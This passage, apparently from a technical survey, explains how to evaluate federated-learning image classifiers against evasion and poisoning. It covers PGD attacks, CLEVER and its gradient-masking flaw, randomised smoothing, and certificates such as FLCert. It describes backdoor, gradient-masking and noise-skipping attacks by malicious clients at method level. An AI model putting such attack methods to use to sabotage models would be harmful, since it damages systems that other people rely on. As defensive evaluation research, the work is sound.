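An evasion test takes much less computation than a poisoning test, because the evaluator attacks one trained model instead of repeating the training. The evaluator sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the attacker may change an input. Evaluators usually measure this distance as either the largest change to any pixel ($\ell_\infty$) or the Euclidean length of the whole change ($\ell_2$). If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST picture by 0.1, the $\ell_\infty$ distance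 is 0.1 but the $\ell_2$ distance is 2.8, so the evaluator needs to state which distance the limit uses.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an $\ell_\infty$ limit and an input with true label $y$, the attacker repeats

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\mathrm{loss}(x^{(t)},y)\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the model's loss. The attacker takes a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. The accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards.

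An evasion attacker can choose a different attack for each input, so an evaluator who runs several attacks should count an input as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly, and each of two attacks fools it on 30 of them, with ten pictures in common. The accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 50% when both are counted.

In a federation, the attacker may be a client. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) studies clients who compute altered inputs on their own copy of the model and use them against other clients, and compares these attackers with outsiders, who have to train a substitute model. A malicious client has the exact gradients if everyone uses the same global model, but if clients fine-tune personal versions, the altered inputs have to transfer from one version to another.

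Inputs altered to fool one model often fool another. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), undefended federated models classified 88 to 98% of ordinary pictures correctly, but transferred attacks reduced their accuracy to nearly zero. The attacks tended to be slightly less effective when clients' data differed. An evaluator should therefore attack the global model directly and also test whether alterations made on one client's version fool another's.

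The usual defence is adversarial training, in which clients alter their own examples to fool the model, then train it to classify the altered versions correctly. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* reports that Kim and colleagues improved robustness by 60% by combining adversarial training with personalisation.

### The older meaning of "empirical robustness"

In earlier sections, empirical robustness meant the performance a model keeps under the attacks that an evaluator ran. In work on evasion, the same term can mean the average size of the change that one attack needs. IBM's testing library uses this older sense, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains. If the attack turns input $x_i$ into $\rho(x_i)$, and $I$ is the set of test inputs on which it changes the model's answer, then

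$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac1{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{\lVert\rho(x_i)-x_i\rVert}{\lVert x_i\rVert}.$$

The formula leaves out every input on which the attack failed, so a less robust model can get a higher score, which is supposed to be better. Suppose an attack fools one model on a single picture out of 100, with a change of 2%, and fools another model on all 100, with changes of 3%. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so the model that was fooled every time looks more robust.

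Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues use "empirical robustness" in both senses. Their review of earlier work lists it beside CLEVER as a way to measure a trained model. Their own metric of that name is the poisoning test described earlier, although its definition starts from small changes to inputs.

### How CLEVER estimates a safe distance

CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed this score not to depend on any particular attack. Let $f_j(x)$ be the model's logit for class $j$ (its raw score before conversion to a probability), and let $c$ be the class the model predicts for the input $x_0$. The margin over class $j$ is $g_j(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x)$, and the prediction can't change to $j$ until this margin falls to zero.

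Suppose that within a distance $R$ of $x_0$ the margin never changes by more than $L_j$ per unit of distance. This $L_j$ is a local Lipschitz constant, and it equals the length of the steepest gradient in the region. (For $\ell_2$ distances, this is the gradient's ordinary length, and for $\ell_\infty$ distances, the sum of its absolute values.) An alteration $\delta$ then leaves a margin of at least

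$$g_j(x_0+\delta)\ge g_j(x_0)-L_j\lVert\delta\rVert ,$$

which stays positive as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert<g_j(x_0)/L_j$. The prediction is therefore safe up to the distance

$$\min\Big\{\min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j},\;R\Big\}.$$

The minimum covers all the other classes because the runner-up is not always the closest. A runner-up with a margin of 2 and a constant of 4 is at least 0.5 away, while a third class with a margin of 3 and a constant of 12 may be only 0.25 away.

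All of this is a theorem, but only if the constants are known. Finding the steepest gradient of a large network is generally infeasible, so CLEVER estimates it for each class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the input, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the greatest length.
2. Do this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent samples can approach only three types of distribution after rescaling, and this is the type with a finite upper limit. Use the fitted limit as the estimate of $L_j$.
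4. Divide the margin by the estimate, and cap the result at 5.

With a margin of 2 and an estimated maximum gradient norm of 4, the CLEVER score is 0.5. If the sampling missed a gradient with norm 10, the true safe distance could be as small as 0.2, so CLEVER estimates a lower bound on that distance but doesn't prove one.

Weng and colleagues found that the Weibull distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly all images. But a good fit doesn't rule out a steep region that no sample reached. If such a region takes up a millionth of the ball, all 512,000 samples miss it about 60% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image also has 3,072 values, and in a ball of that dimension practically all uniformly drawn points lie in the outermost 1% of the radius. The algorithm therefore measures gradients at a distance of about 5 from the image, even when it returns a safe distance of 0.5.

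A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack, but some of the scores Weng and colleagues report do. When the attacker aimed for the least likely class, the $\ell_2$ score exceeded the size of a successful attack on 25% of images for one ImageNet network, Inception-v3, and on 4% for two others. For a small CIFAR-10 network, attacks aimed at the runner-up class succeeded at an average distance of 0.26, while the average score was 0.60. Weng and colleagues point out that the score was below the attack's size in most cases and that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. CLEVER may still be useful for rough comparisons between models.

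Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the metric. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022), adversarial training raised a model's empirical robustness in the older sense from 0.0616 to 0.0648 but lowered its average CLEVER score from 0.0056 to 0.0045. The scores varied too much between inputs for either change to be strong evidence.

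### Goodfellow's objection

Within months, Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, criticized the method in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking is anything that makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors.

His example rounds each input value up to one of 255 levels before passing it to a vulnerable network. The rounded value stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then treats the whole model as constant and gives it the highest possible score, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

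The theorem doesn't apply to a function that jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The Lipschitz constant is then finite but enormous, and the sampling can still miss it. For a picture with 784 pixels, if the ramps take up a ten-billionth of each step, all 512,000 samples would miss them with about 96% probability. Limited numerical precision can accidentally have the same effect by rounding a small gradient to zero. The evaluator then can't tell a robust model from a failed estimate.

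Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They made three main points:

- CLEVER uses logits, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when a model converts very confident scores to probabilities. This is a good answer to one common kind of masking. If someone multiplies all the logits by 100, the margin and its gradient both grow a hundredfold, and the score stays the same.
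- Sampling many random points makes it likely that some lie outside a small masked region.
- The tool is for designers who know how their network works. If it contains a rounding step, they can run that step as usual but treat it as if it changed nothing when they compute gradients.

In a test of the last point on a large ImageNet network, masking no longer raised the score. For attacks aimed at the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

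Weng and colleagues concluded that they had remedied Goodfellow's concerns, but they answered only part of them. Goodfellow had already accepted that users might get reasonable estimates if they knew about the masking and could remove it. The result is still an estimate, and the reply gives no way to detect masking that the user doesn't know about. This gap is serious in federated learning, because a malicious client may have added the masking.

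### CLEVER inside a trust score

FederatedTrust rescales the final model's CLEVER score from 0–4 to 0–1, in steps of 0.05 for every 0.2. The published figures are consistent with weighting the robustness pillar's four metrics equally. If so, CLEVER makes up a quarter of that pillar's score and a twenty-fourth of the trust score, so a drop in CLEVER from 4 to 0 would lower a model's trust score by only about 0.04.

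Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues ran three experiments on handwriting (FEMNIST):

| Clients | Rounds | Differential privacy | Certified robustness, normalised | Robustness pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | none | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 25 | $\varepsilon=20$ | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50 | $\varepsilon=6$ | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The certified metric fell by almost three quarters from the second experiment to the third, but the pillar's score rose because the federation had more clients.

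They suggest that certified robustness fell because more clients and more rounds give attackers more chances to insert backdoors. But no attacker took part in the experiments, and CLEVER's formula includes neither the number of clients nor the number of rounds. The lower scores mean only that the estimated safe distance around the inputs was smaller. The number of clients, the length of training and the privacy noise all changed together, so the experiments can't show which of them lowered the scores.

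More fundamentally, CLEVER holds the model's parameters fixed and varies the input, whereas a malicious client changes the parameters. Suppose a client has planted a backdoor whose trigger turns nine black pixels white. The trigger moves a picture an $\ell_2$ distance of 3, so a model with a CLEVER score of 0.5 can still contain the backdoor, even if the estimate is exactly right. If poisoning makes a model give the same answer to every input, all its gradients are zero and it gets the highest possible score. The score also can't measure how well the aggregation rule resists attack. Two federations that end up with the same model get the same score, even if one could withstand four malicious clients and the other none.

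Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues nevertheless write that their implementation considers certified robustness against poisoning. To assess that, they would have needed to run a poisoning attack or use a certificate for training, such as FLCert's.

### Randomised smoothing

There are real certificates for altered inputs. The most widely applicable comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, run the model on many noisy copies and return the most common answer. (CRFL, described earlier, adds noise to the parameters instead.) If the top two classes win shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all possible noisy copies, no alteration with an $\ell_2$ length below

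$$\mathrm{radius}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$.

The proof uses the worst case, which is the model that would lose the most votes when the input moves by $\delta$. With two classes, this model has a straight boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its winning share falls from $p_1$ to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_1=0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_1)\approx1.28$. An alteration of length 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% of the vote, and the share can't fall to 50% until the length reaches 0.64. The radius formula gives the same value, since $p_2=0.1$.

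Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence bound on $p_1$. The chance of a wrong certificate is at most 0.1% per input. CLEVER also relies on random samples, but it estimates a maximum from them, while smoothing estimates a share. A region that the noise hits once in a million tries can change a share by only a millionth, but if it contains the steepest gradient, it can change a maximum by any amount.

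These were their results on ImageNet:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 covers an attack that changes one pixel value from 0 to 255, or a thousand values by 8 each. More noise extends the radius but lowers accuracy. As with CRFL, the certificate applies only to the version of the model that votes over noisy copies.

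Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so 10,000 pictures would have taken nearly 13 days on one graphics card. Later work has tried to improve accuracy and reduce computation. One approach removes the noise from each copy before classifying it, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which also generate images, achieve state-of-the-art results at this step. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation but have "marginal" guarantees, which in statistics usually means guarantees that hold on average over inputs rather than for each one.

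### Input certificates for federated models

Smoothing works on a federated model as it does on any other. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* tested it on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and MNIST, against rotations and shifts of the image as well as changes to pixel values. For rotations, smoothing adds noise to the angle, and the certificate is a range of angles within which the prediction can't change.

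Federated training raised certified accuracy against rotation by over 20%, compared with clients training alone, when the data was spread over 10 or 20 clients. It helped little with four clients, because each already had enough data. Certified accuracy also improved greatly when clients trained an ordinary federated model and then fine-tuned it on noisy or rotated pictures. But all the clients in these tests were honest and had similar data, so the results don't show whether the gains would remain under poisoning.

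Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, studied malicious clients who make a model look robust. They simulated 500 clients, 35% of them malicious, and sampled five per round. The server combined the clients' updates using the median, which fails if at least three of the five are malicious, as happens in about 23% of rounds. The attackers waited for such a round near the end of training and substituted a model that masks its gradients. Standard PGD makes no progress against this model, but an attacker who knows how the masking works can undo it and compute effective alterations to the inputs.

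The server's check used abstract interpretation, which tracks a whole set of inputs through the network at once. If two inputs each lie between 0 and 0.5, for example, their sum must lie between 0 and 1. The method calculates such limits layer by layer, and it certifies a prediction if the correct class still has the highest score everywhere within the final limits. These were the results on MNIST:

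| Model | Accuracy under PGD, limit 0.25 | Certified accuracy, limit 0.1 | Certified accuracy, limit 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adversarial training | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0% |
| Masked gradients | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor | 94.1% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who ran only PGD would have preferred either sabotaged model to the honest one. Certification exposed both at a limit of 0.1. At 0.25, the limit used in training, certification failed even for the honest model, so PGD and certification together show only that its true accuracy is between 0% and about 92%. The server could still distinguish the models at this limit by using a certified bound on their loss, which was far higher for the sabotaged ones.

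Zizzo and colleagues then told the attacker exactly which pictures the server would check. The attacker tried to match the honest model's certified loss on those pictures while keeping the hidden weakness elsewhere. On MNIST, the attack stalled at 500 pictures after 72 hours, and the model actually became more robust as the number of pictures grew. On CIFAR-10, the attack didn't produce a working model.

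The proof covers only the pictures that the server checks, and the only evidence that robustness extends to other pictures is experimental. The server also needs clean data of its own. It accepts a new model if the model's accuracy figures are at least 90% of the previous round's and its certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Attackers who could coordinate over many rounds might therefore weaken the model gradually. Zizzo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers join at random.

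## Whether a certificate can replace the tests

In Zizzo and colleagues' experiments, the sabotaged models did better than the honest one under a standard attack, and only certification exposed them. A certificate can replace attack tests if it covers the attackers the operator worries about and guarantees enough accuracy, because then nobody needs to look for stronger attacks of that kind. Published certificates for federated learning seldom meet both conditions.

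### The case for replacement

Defences that pass their tests have repeatedly failed against later attacks. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of such failures. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's optimised attacks broke Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. Researchers then turned to newer defences such as centered clipping, FLAME and FLDetector, which Yang and colleagues also broke. With 10% of clients malicious, FLAME limited a distributed backdoor attack (DBA) to a 1% success rate on clothing images. An attack fitted to FLAME reached 95%, and a version that used no knowledge of the defence or the honest clients' updates reached 77%.

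A defence's designers can also be wrong about which attack is worst. In federated ranking learning (FRL), each client ranks the connections of a fixed random network by importance, and the server combines the rankings by vote and keeps the top connections. FRL's designers assumed that the worst attack was to submit reversed rankings. In *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that with 20% malicious clients, this attack reduced the model's accuracy on MNIST by 0.6%, while their own attack reduced it by 56%.

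A certificate would end this cycle for every attacker within its limits. According to its abstract, *FLCert* guarantees that a bounded number of malicious clients cannot change a certified prediction "no matter what poisoning attacks they use". Xie and colleagues make the same argument for their certificate, which is based on differential privacy. Within those limits, the evaluator can skip the search for stronger attacks, which has no natural end.

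A certificate doesn't necessarily take less computation than the tests. The minimum set of attacks described earlier needs 80 runs for one share of malicious clients, while Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for their main certified results, about twelve times as many. But the same 1,000 models give the certified accuracy for every number of malicious clients, and the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the work when a new attack appears.

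### A limit smaller than one shade of grey

Yang and colleagues also ran their backdoor attack on CRFL, which certifies a single model by clipping its parameters and adding noise to them. CRFL certified no test picture once the trigger's $\ell_2$ size exceeded 0.0035. The smallest possible change to an ordinary digital picture moves one pixel by one of its 255 steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change has a size of 0.0039, so the certificate covered no trigger that anyone could put in such a picture.

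The result fits the theory. In the earlier worked example, the radius fell to 0.008 when a malicious client scaled its update by 100, and Yang and colleagues' backdoor attackers also scale their updates. The radius grew with more clients and shorter training. The certificate may not have been valid, because its proof requires a convex loss and Yang and colleagues normally use convolutional networks.

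They take the result to show that CRFL struggles to defend against their attack. But for CRFL they report only certified accuracy, not how often the backdoor worked. A certified accuracy of zero means that the proof couldn't guarantee any prediction. The model may still have resisted the trigger, which an operator can find out only by attacking it.

### An attack on FLCert

FLCert is a good test of the claim that a proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Cao and colleagues published it in 2022, before Gong and colleagues' attack appeared in March 2025. The proof makes no assumption about how each group trains, so it also applies to groups that train by ranking.

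On CIFAR-10, Gong and colleagues report an "attack impact" against FLCert of 83.33% with 10% malicious clients and 86.53% with 20%. The impact is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy without an attack. If the accuracy without an attack was close to the 85.3% that FRL reached on its own, the attacks reduced it to about 14% and 11%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

This can't mean that the attack overturned certified predictions. The default federation has 1,000 clients, so 10% means 100 malicious clients. A picture with a valid certificate against 100 malicious clients stays correctly classified whatever those clients do. If the system worked as the proof requires, at most about 14% of the pictures had such a certificate.

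Gong and colleagues don't report the number of groups, the vote counts or the certified accuracy, so readers can't tell whether any picture had a certificate. FLCert needs more than 200 groups to certify anything against 100 malicious clients, and more than 400 groups for 200. If they used groups of 25, the number of clients their server normally samples per round, there would be only 40 groups, and FLCert could certify predictions against at most 19 malicious clients. With 100 malicious clients spread at random, about 93% of those groups would contain at least one, so a failed vote would not be surprising.

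Another possibility is that the groups in this test shared a global model, which FLCert's groups don't do. A malicious client could then affect all the groups, and the guarantee wouldn't apply. Their explanation of the result suggests this, because they write that the attack gradually manipulates the global model, which then influences the local models.

The result is therefore not evidence against the proof, but it is useful to operators, who could easily make the same mistakes by choosing too few groups or letting the groups share a model. An attack test can expose either mistake, but reading the proof alone would not.

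### Attackers who ignore the rules

Xie and colleagues' certificate holds whatever updates malicious clients send, provided a trusted server adds the privacy noise. If clients add the noise themselves, the certificate relies on the assumption that even malicious ones run the training program correctly. Xie and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that clients often run a program the operator supplies. But someone who controls the device can replace that program.

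In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who could skip the privacy noise that honest clients added to their own training. A fifth of the clients in each round were malicious, and their backdoor succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across four image and text datasets and six defences, including Krum, FLAME and FreqFed. All six defences try to filter out malicious updates, and none is a certificate.

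Li and colleagues' result is a good reason not to rely on noise that clients add themselves. They present it as a challenge to the view that differential privacy protects against backdoors, and they cite Xie and colleagues' certificate as support for that view. But the result doesn't contradict the certificate, which assumes that every client runs the program correctly. The attackers broke that condition, and Xie and colleagues explicitly leave attackers who skip the noise to future work. The result doesn't contradict the version with a trusted server either, because the server adds the noise in that version.

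Even attackers who added the required noise would have poisoned far more data than the certificate covers. Li and colleagues set $\varepsilon=5$ for MNIST and $\varepsilon=20$ for the CIFAR datasets. Xie and colleagues' formula, with the $\delta=0.00001$ they use when clients add the noise, covers at most one poisoned training example in the whole federation at $\varepsilon=5$ and none at $\varepsilon=20$, even for a perfectly confident model. If each of Li and colleagues' 120 clients held an equal share of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, the six malicious clients in a single round would have about 1,500 poisoned pictures between them. In one MNIST test with no filter, attackers who added the required noise succeeded 96.6% of the time.

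Some systems can enforce the rule. In the newer Gboard system, training takes place on the server, so a malicious phone cannot skip the noise. For every assumption in a certificate, an evaluator should ask what would stop an attacker from breaking it, and should give little weight to a safeguard that runs on the attacker's own phone.

Operators can also break a certificate's assumptions by adding another defence. Xie and colleagues write that their certificate still holds in this case, because further processing of a private result can't make it less private. That argument covers only what the server does after it adds the noise, and a filter such as Krum works on the individual updates before that step. One changed update can alter which of the other updates the filter keeps, so the total may change by much more than the length of one update. The noise is only large enough to hide a change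 of one update's length, so an operator who adds such a filter needs a new proof.

### Certified and measured accuracy on the same model

Xie and colleagues give both figures for models that 200 clients trained to distinguish aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. They ran four attacks: Min-Max, Min-Sum, a backdoor with updates scaled by 100, and label flipping with the same scaling. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of the four. Without an attack, accuracy was 85.2% at $\varepsilon=0.32$ and 88.05% at $\varepsilon=0.77$.

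| Malicious clients | Certified, $\varepsilon=0.32$ | Measured, $\varepsilon=0.32$ | Certified, $\varepsilon=0.77$ | Measured, $\varepsilon=0.77$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5% | 85.1% | 17.65% | 87.65% |
| 3 | 21.85% | 83.9% | 1.4% | 87.15% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 83.4% | 0% | 86.2% |
| 10 | 0% | 82.35% | 0% | 85.25% |

An operator would choose $\varepsilon=0.77$ based on the tests alone, because it did better in every row, but $\varepsilon=0.32$ based on the certificates alone.

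Certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, needs comparing with what a trivial model would achieve. A program that ignored its training data and always answered "aeroplane" would be right on half the pictures, however many clients were malicious. Its certified accuracy would therefore be 50%, higher than any certified figure in the table.

The zeros in the bottom row, for ten malicious clients, follow from the formula alone and could have been calculated without training a model. With the $\delta$ used here (0.0029), the formula can't certify a prediction against more than seven malicious clients at $\varepsilon=0.32$, or more than three at $\varepsilon=0.77$, even if the model is always certain and right.

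The gap between certified and measured accuracy can come from a loose proof, weak attacks, or both. The proof is certainly loose here. The tighter argument for two classes, from the section on certificates for training, raises the limit at $\varepsilon=0.32$ from seven malicious clients to 13. With ten malicious clients, it would certify any picture that the models classify correctly with an average confidence of about 98.7% or more.

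The attacks were probably weak too. None of them was adapted to this defence, and scaling an update by 100 achieves little when the server shortens it again. Training also seems to have been very short, since comparable models elsewhere in the paper trained for three rounds, starting from a network pretrained on other images. An attack like PoisonedFL, which builds up over many rounds, would have had almost no time to work. Such short training is an advantage of the system if the real federation also trains for three rounds, but it made the test too easy if the real federation trains for 1,000.

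A gap can also arise because the proof allows for an attacker with more luck or control than a real one would have. Suppose FLCert divides 1,000 clients into 500 pairs, and 250 clients are malicious. The certificate has to cover the case where each of them is in a different pair, which would corrupt half the models, so it can't guarantee any prediction. But the server assigns the pairs, and if it does so at random, about 281 pairs will contain no malicious clients. FLCert would then usually classify a picture correctly if nearly all the clean models do. An evaluator who tests only random assignments should report that the measured accuracy is higher than it would be in the worst case.

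An evaluator can investigate the cause of a gap between measured and certified accuracy by trying a better attack and a better proof. The earlier tests were too weak if the attack lowers the measured accuracy, and the earlier proof was too loose if the new one raises the certified accuracy. Xie and colleagues saw a similar gap narrow in their experiments on the attacker's loss, which has a certified minimum. The measured loss moved closer to that minimum as malicious clients poisoned more of their data, and the two were close when there were few malicious clients. Once the measured and certified values nearly meet, there is little point in looking for a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

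Published certificates may also leave out sampling error. Xie and colleagues estimate the models' average confidence from a limited number of training runs, and the certified figures in the table appear to use those estimates without a margin for error. They used 100 models for the measured accuracies. If they used the same number for the certificates, a 99% margin would subtract about 15 percentage points from the confidence in the top label and add about 15 to the confidence in the runner-up. With that margin, no picture could be certified against three malicious clients at $\varepsilon=0.32$, where the table gives 21.85%.

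### What to run, and when

The two kinds of evidence answer different questions:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker reduce accuracy below the required level? | One successful attack proves that they can |
| Will accuracy stay above that level under every attack within stated limits? | A certificate |
| What might happen beyond those limits, or if an assumption fails? | Attack tests |
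| Does the software match the proof? | Code review, and attack tests within the limits |

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can make the expensive ones unnecessary:

1. Decide how many malicious clients the system has to withstand and what accuracy it needs. List the certificate's assumptions and what enforces each of them.
2. Calculate how many malicious clients the certificate could cover if the model were perfect. For FLCert, this is just under half the number of groups. If the answer is too low, change the design or accept that only tests are available.
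3. Run the minimum set of attacks. If one of them reduces accuracy below the required level, reject the defence and don't bother with a certificate.
4. Compute the certified accuracy for several numbers of malicious clients.
5. If it meets the requirement, stop looking for stronger attacks within those limits. Compare it with the accuracies from step 3. If an attack left clearly less accuracy than the certificate guarantees, there is a mistake in the proof, the code or the comparison.
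6. If the required accuracy is between the certified and measured figures, fit attacks to the defence or look for a tighter proof.
7. Test what the certificate leaves out, such as larger numbers of malicious clients, clients that break its assumptions and inputs altered after training.

A certificate replaces tests at step 5. FederatedTrust skipped the tests but did not reach that step, because CLEVER only estimates robustness, and it covers altered inputs rather than poisoned training.

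### Reporting an interval

Suppose an evaluator has these results for a federation of 1,000 clients:

| Malicious clients | Certified accuracy | Lowest measured accuracy | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 82% | between 60% and 82% |
| 50 | 0% | 75% | at most 75% |

With 20 malicious clients, an operator who needs 55% accuracy can rely on the certificate. One who needs 70% can't yet tell whether the system is good enough, because the worst-case accuracy could be above or below 70%. The midpoint of the interval, 71%, doesn't help because it isn't an estimate of the worst case. With 50 malicious clients, an operator who needs 80% should reject the system, since an attack has already reduced accuracy to 75%. One who needs 70% has no guarantee and has to decide how much to trust the search for attacks.

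Both ends of the interval need a margin of error. The certificate should come with the probability that it is wrong, and the accuracy should be measured with new random seeds (see the section on searching for attacks). With a test set of 2,000 pictures, each figure can also be off by about 2 percentage points on new pictures. For an attack success rate, the interval runs from the highest measured rate up to the certified maximum.

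A phrase such as "certified robust to poisoning" is too vague to be useful, because it leaves out the number of malicious clients, the accuracy and the assumptions. For the federation in the example, assuming that it uses differential privacy with a trusted server and is 86% accurate without an attack, a good statement would be:

Without an attack, the system classifies 86% of the test pictures correctly. If up to 20 of the 1,000 clients are malicious, the certificate guarantees with 99% confidence that the system still classifies at least 60% correctly, whatever updates those clients send. The most damaging attack found so far within that limit reduced accuracy to 82%. With 50 malicious clients there is no guarantee, and the most damaging attack found reduced accuracy to 75%. The guarantee requires the server to limit the length of every update and add the noise itself, and each fake account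 counts as a malicious client. It applies to the average prediction of many trained models, not to any one of them, and does not cover a dishonest server or inputs that someone alters after training. The appendix lists the attacks, what the attackers knew and how many training runs the search used.
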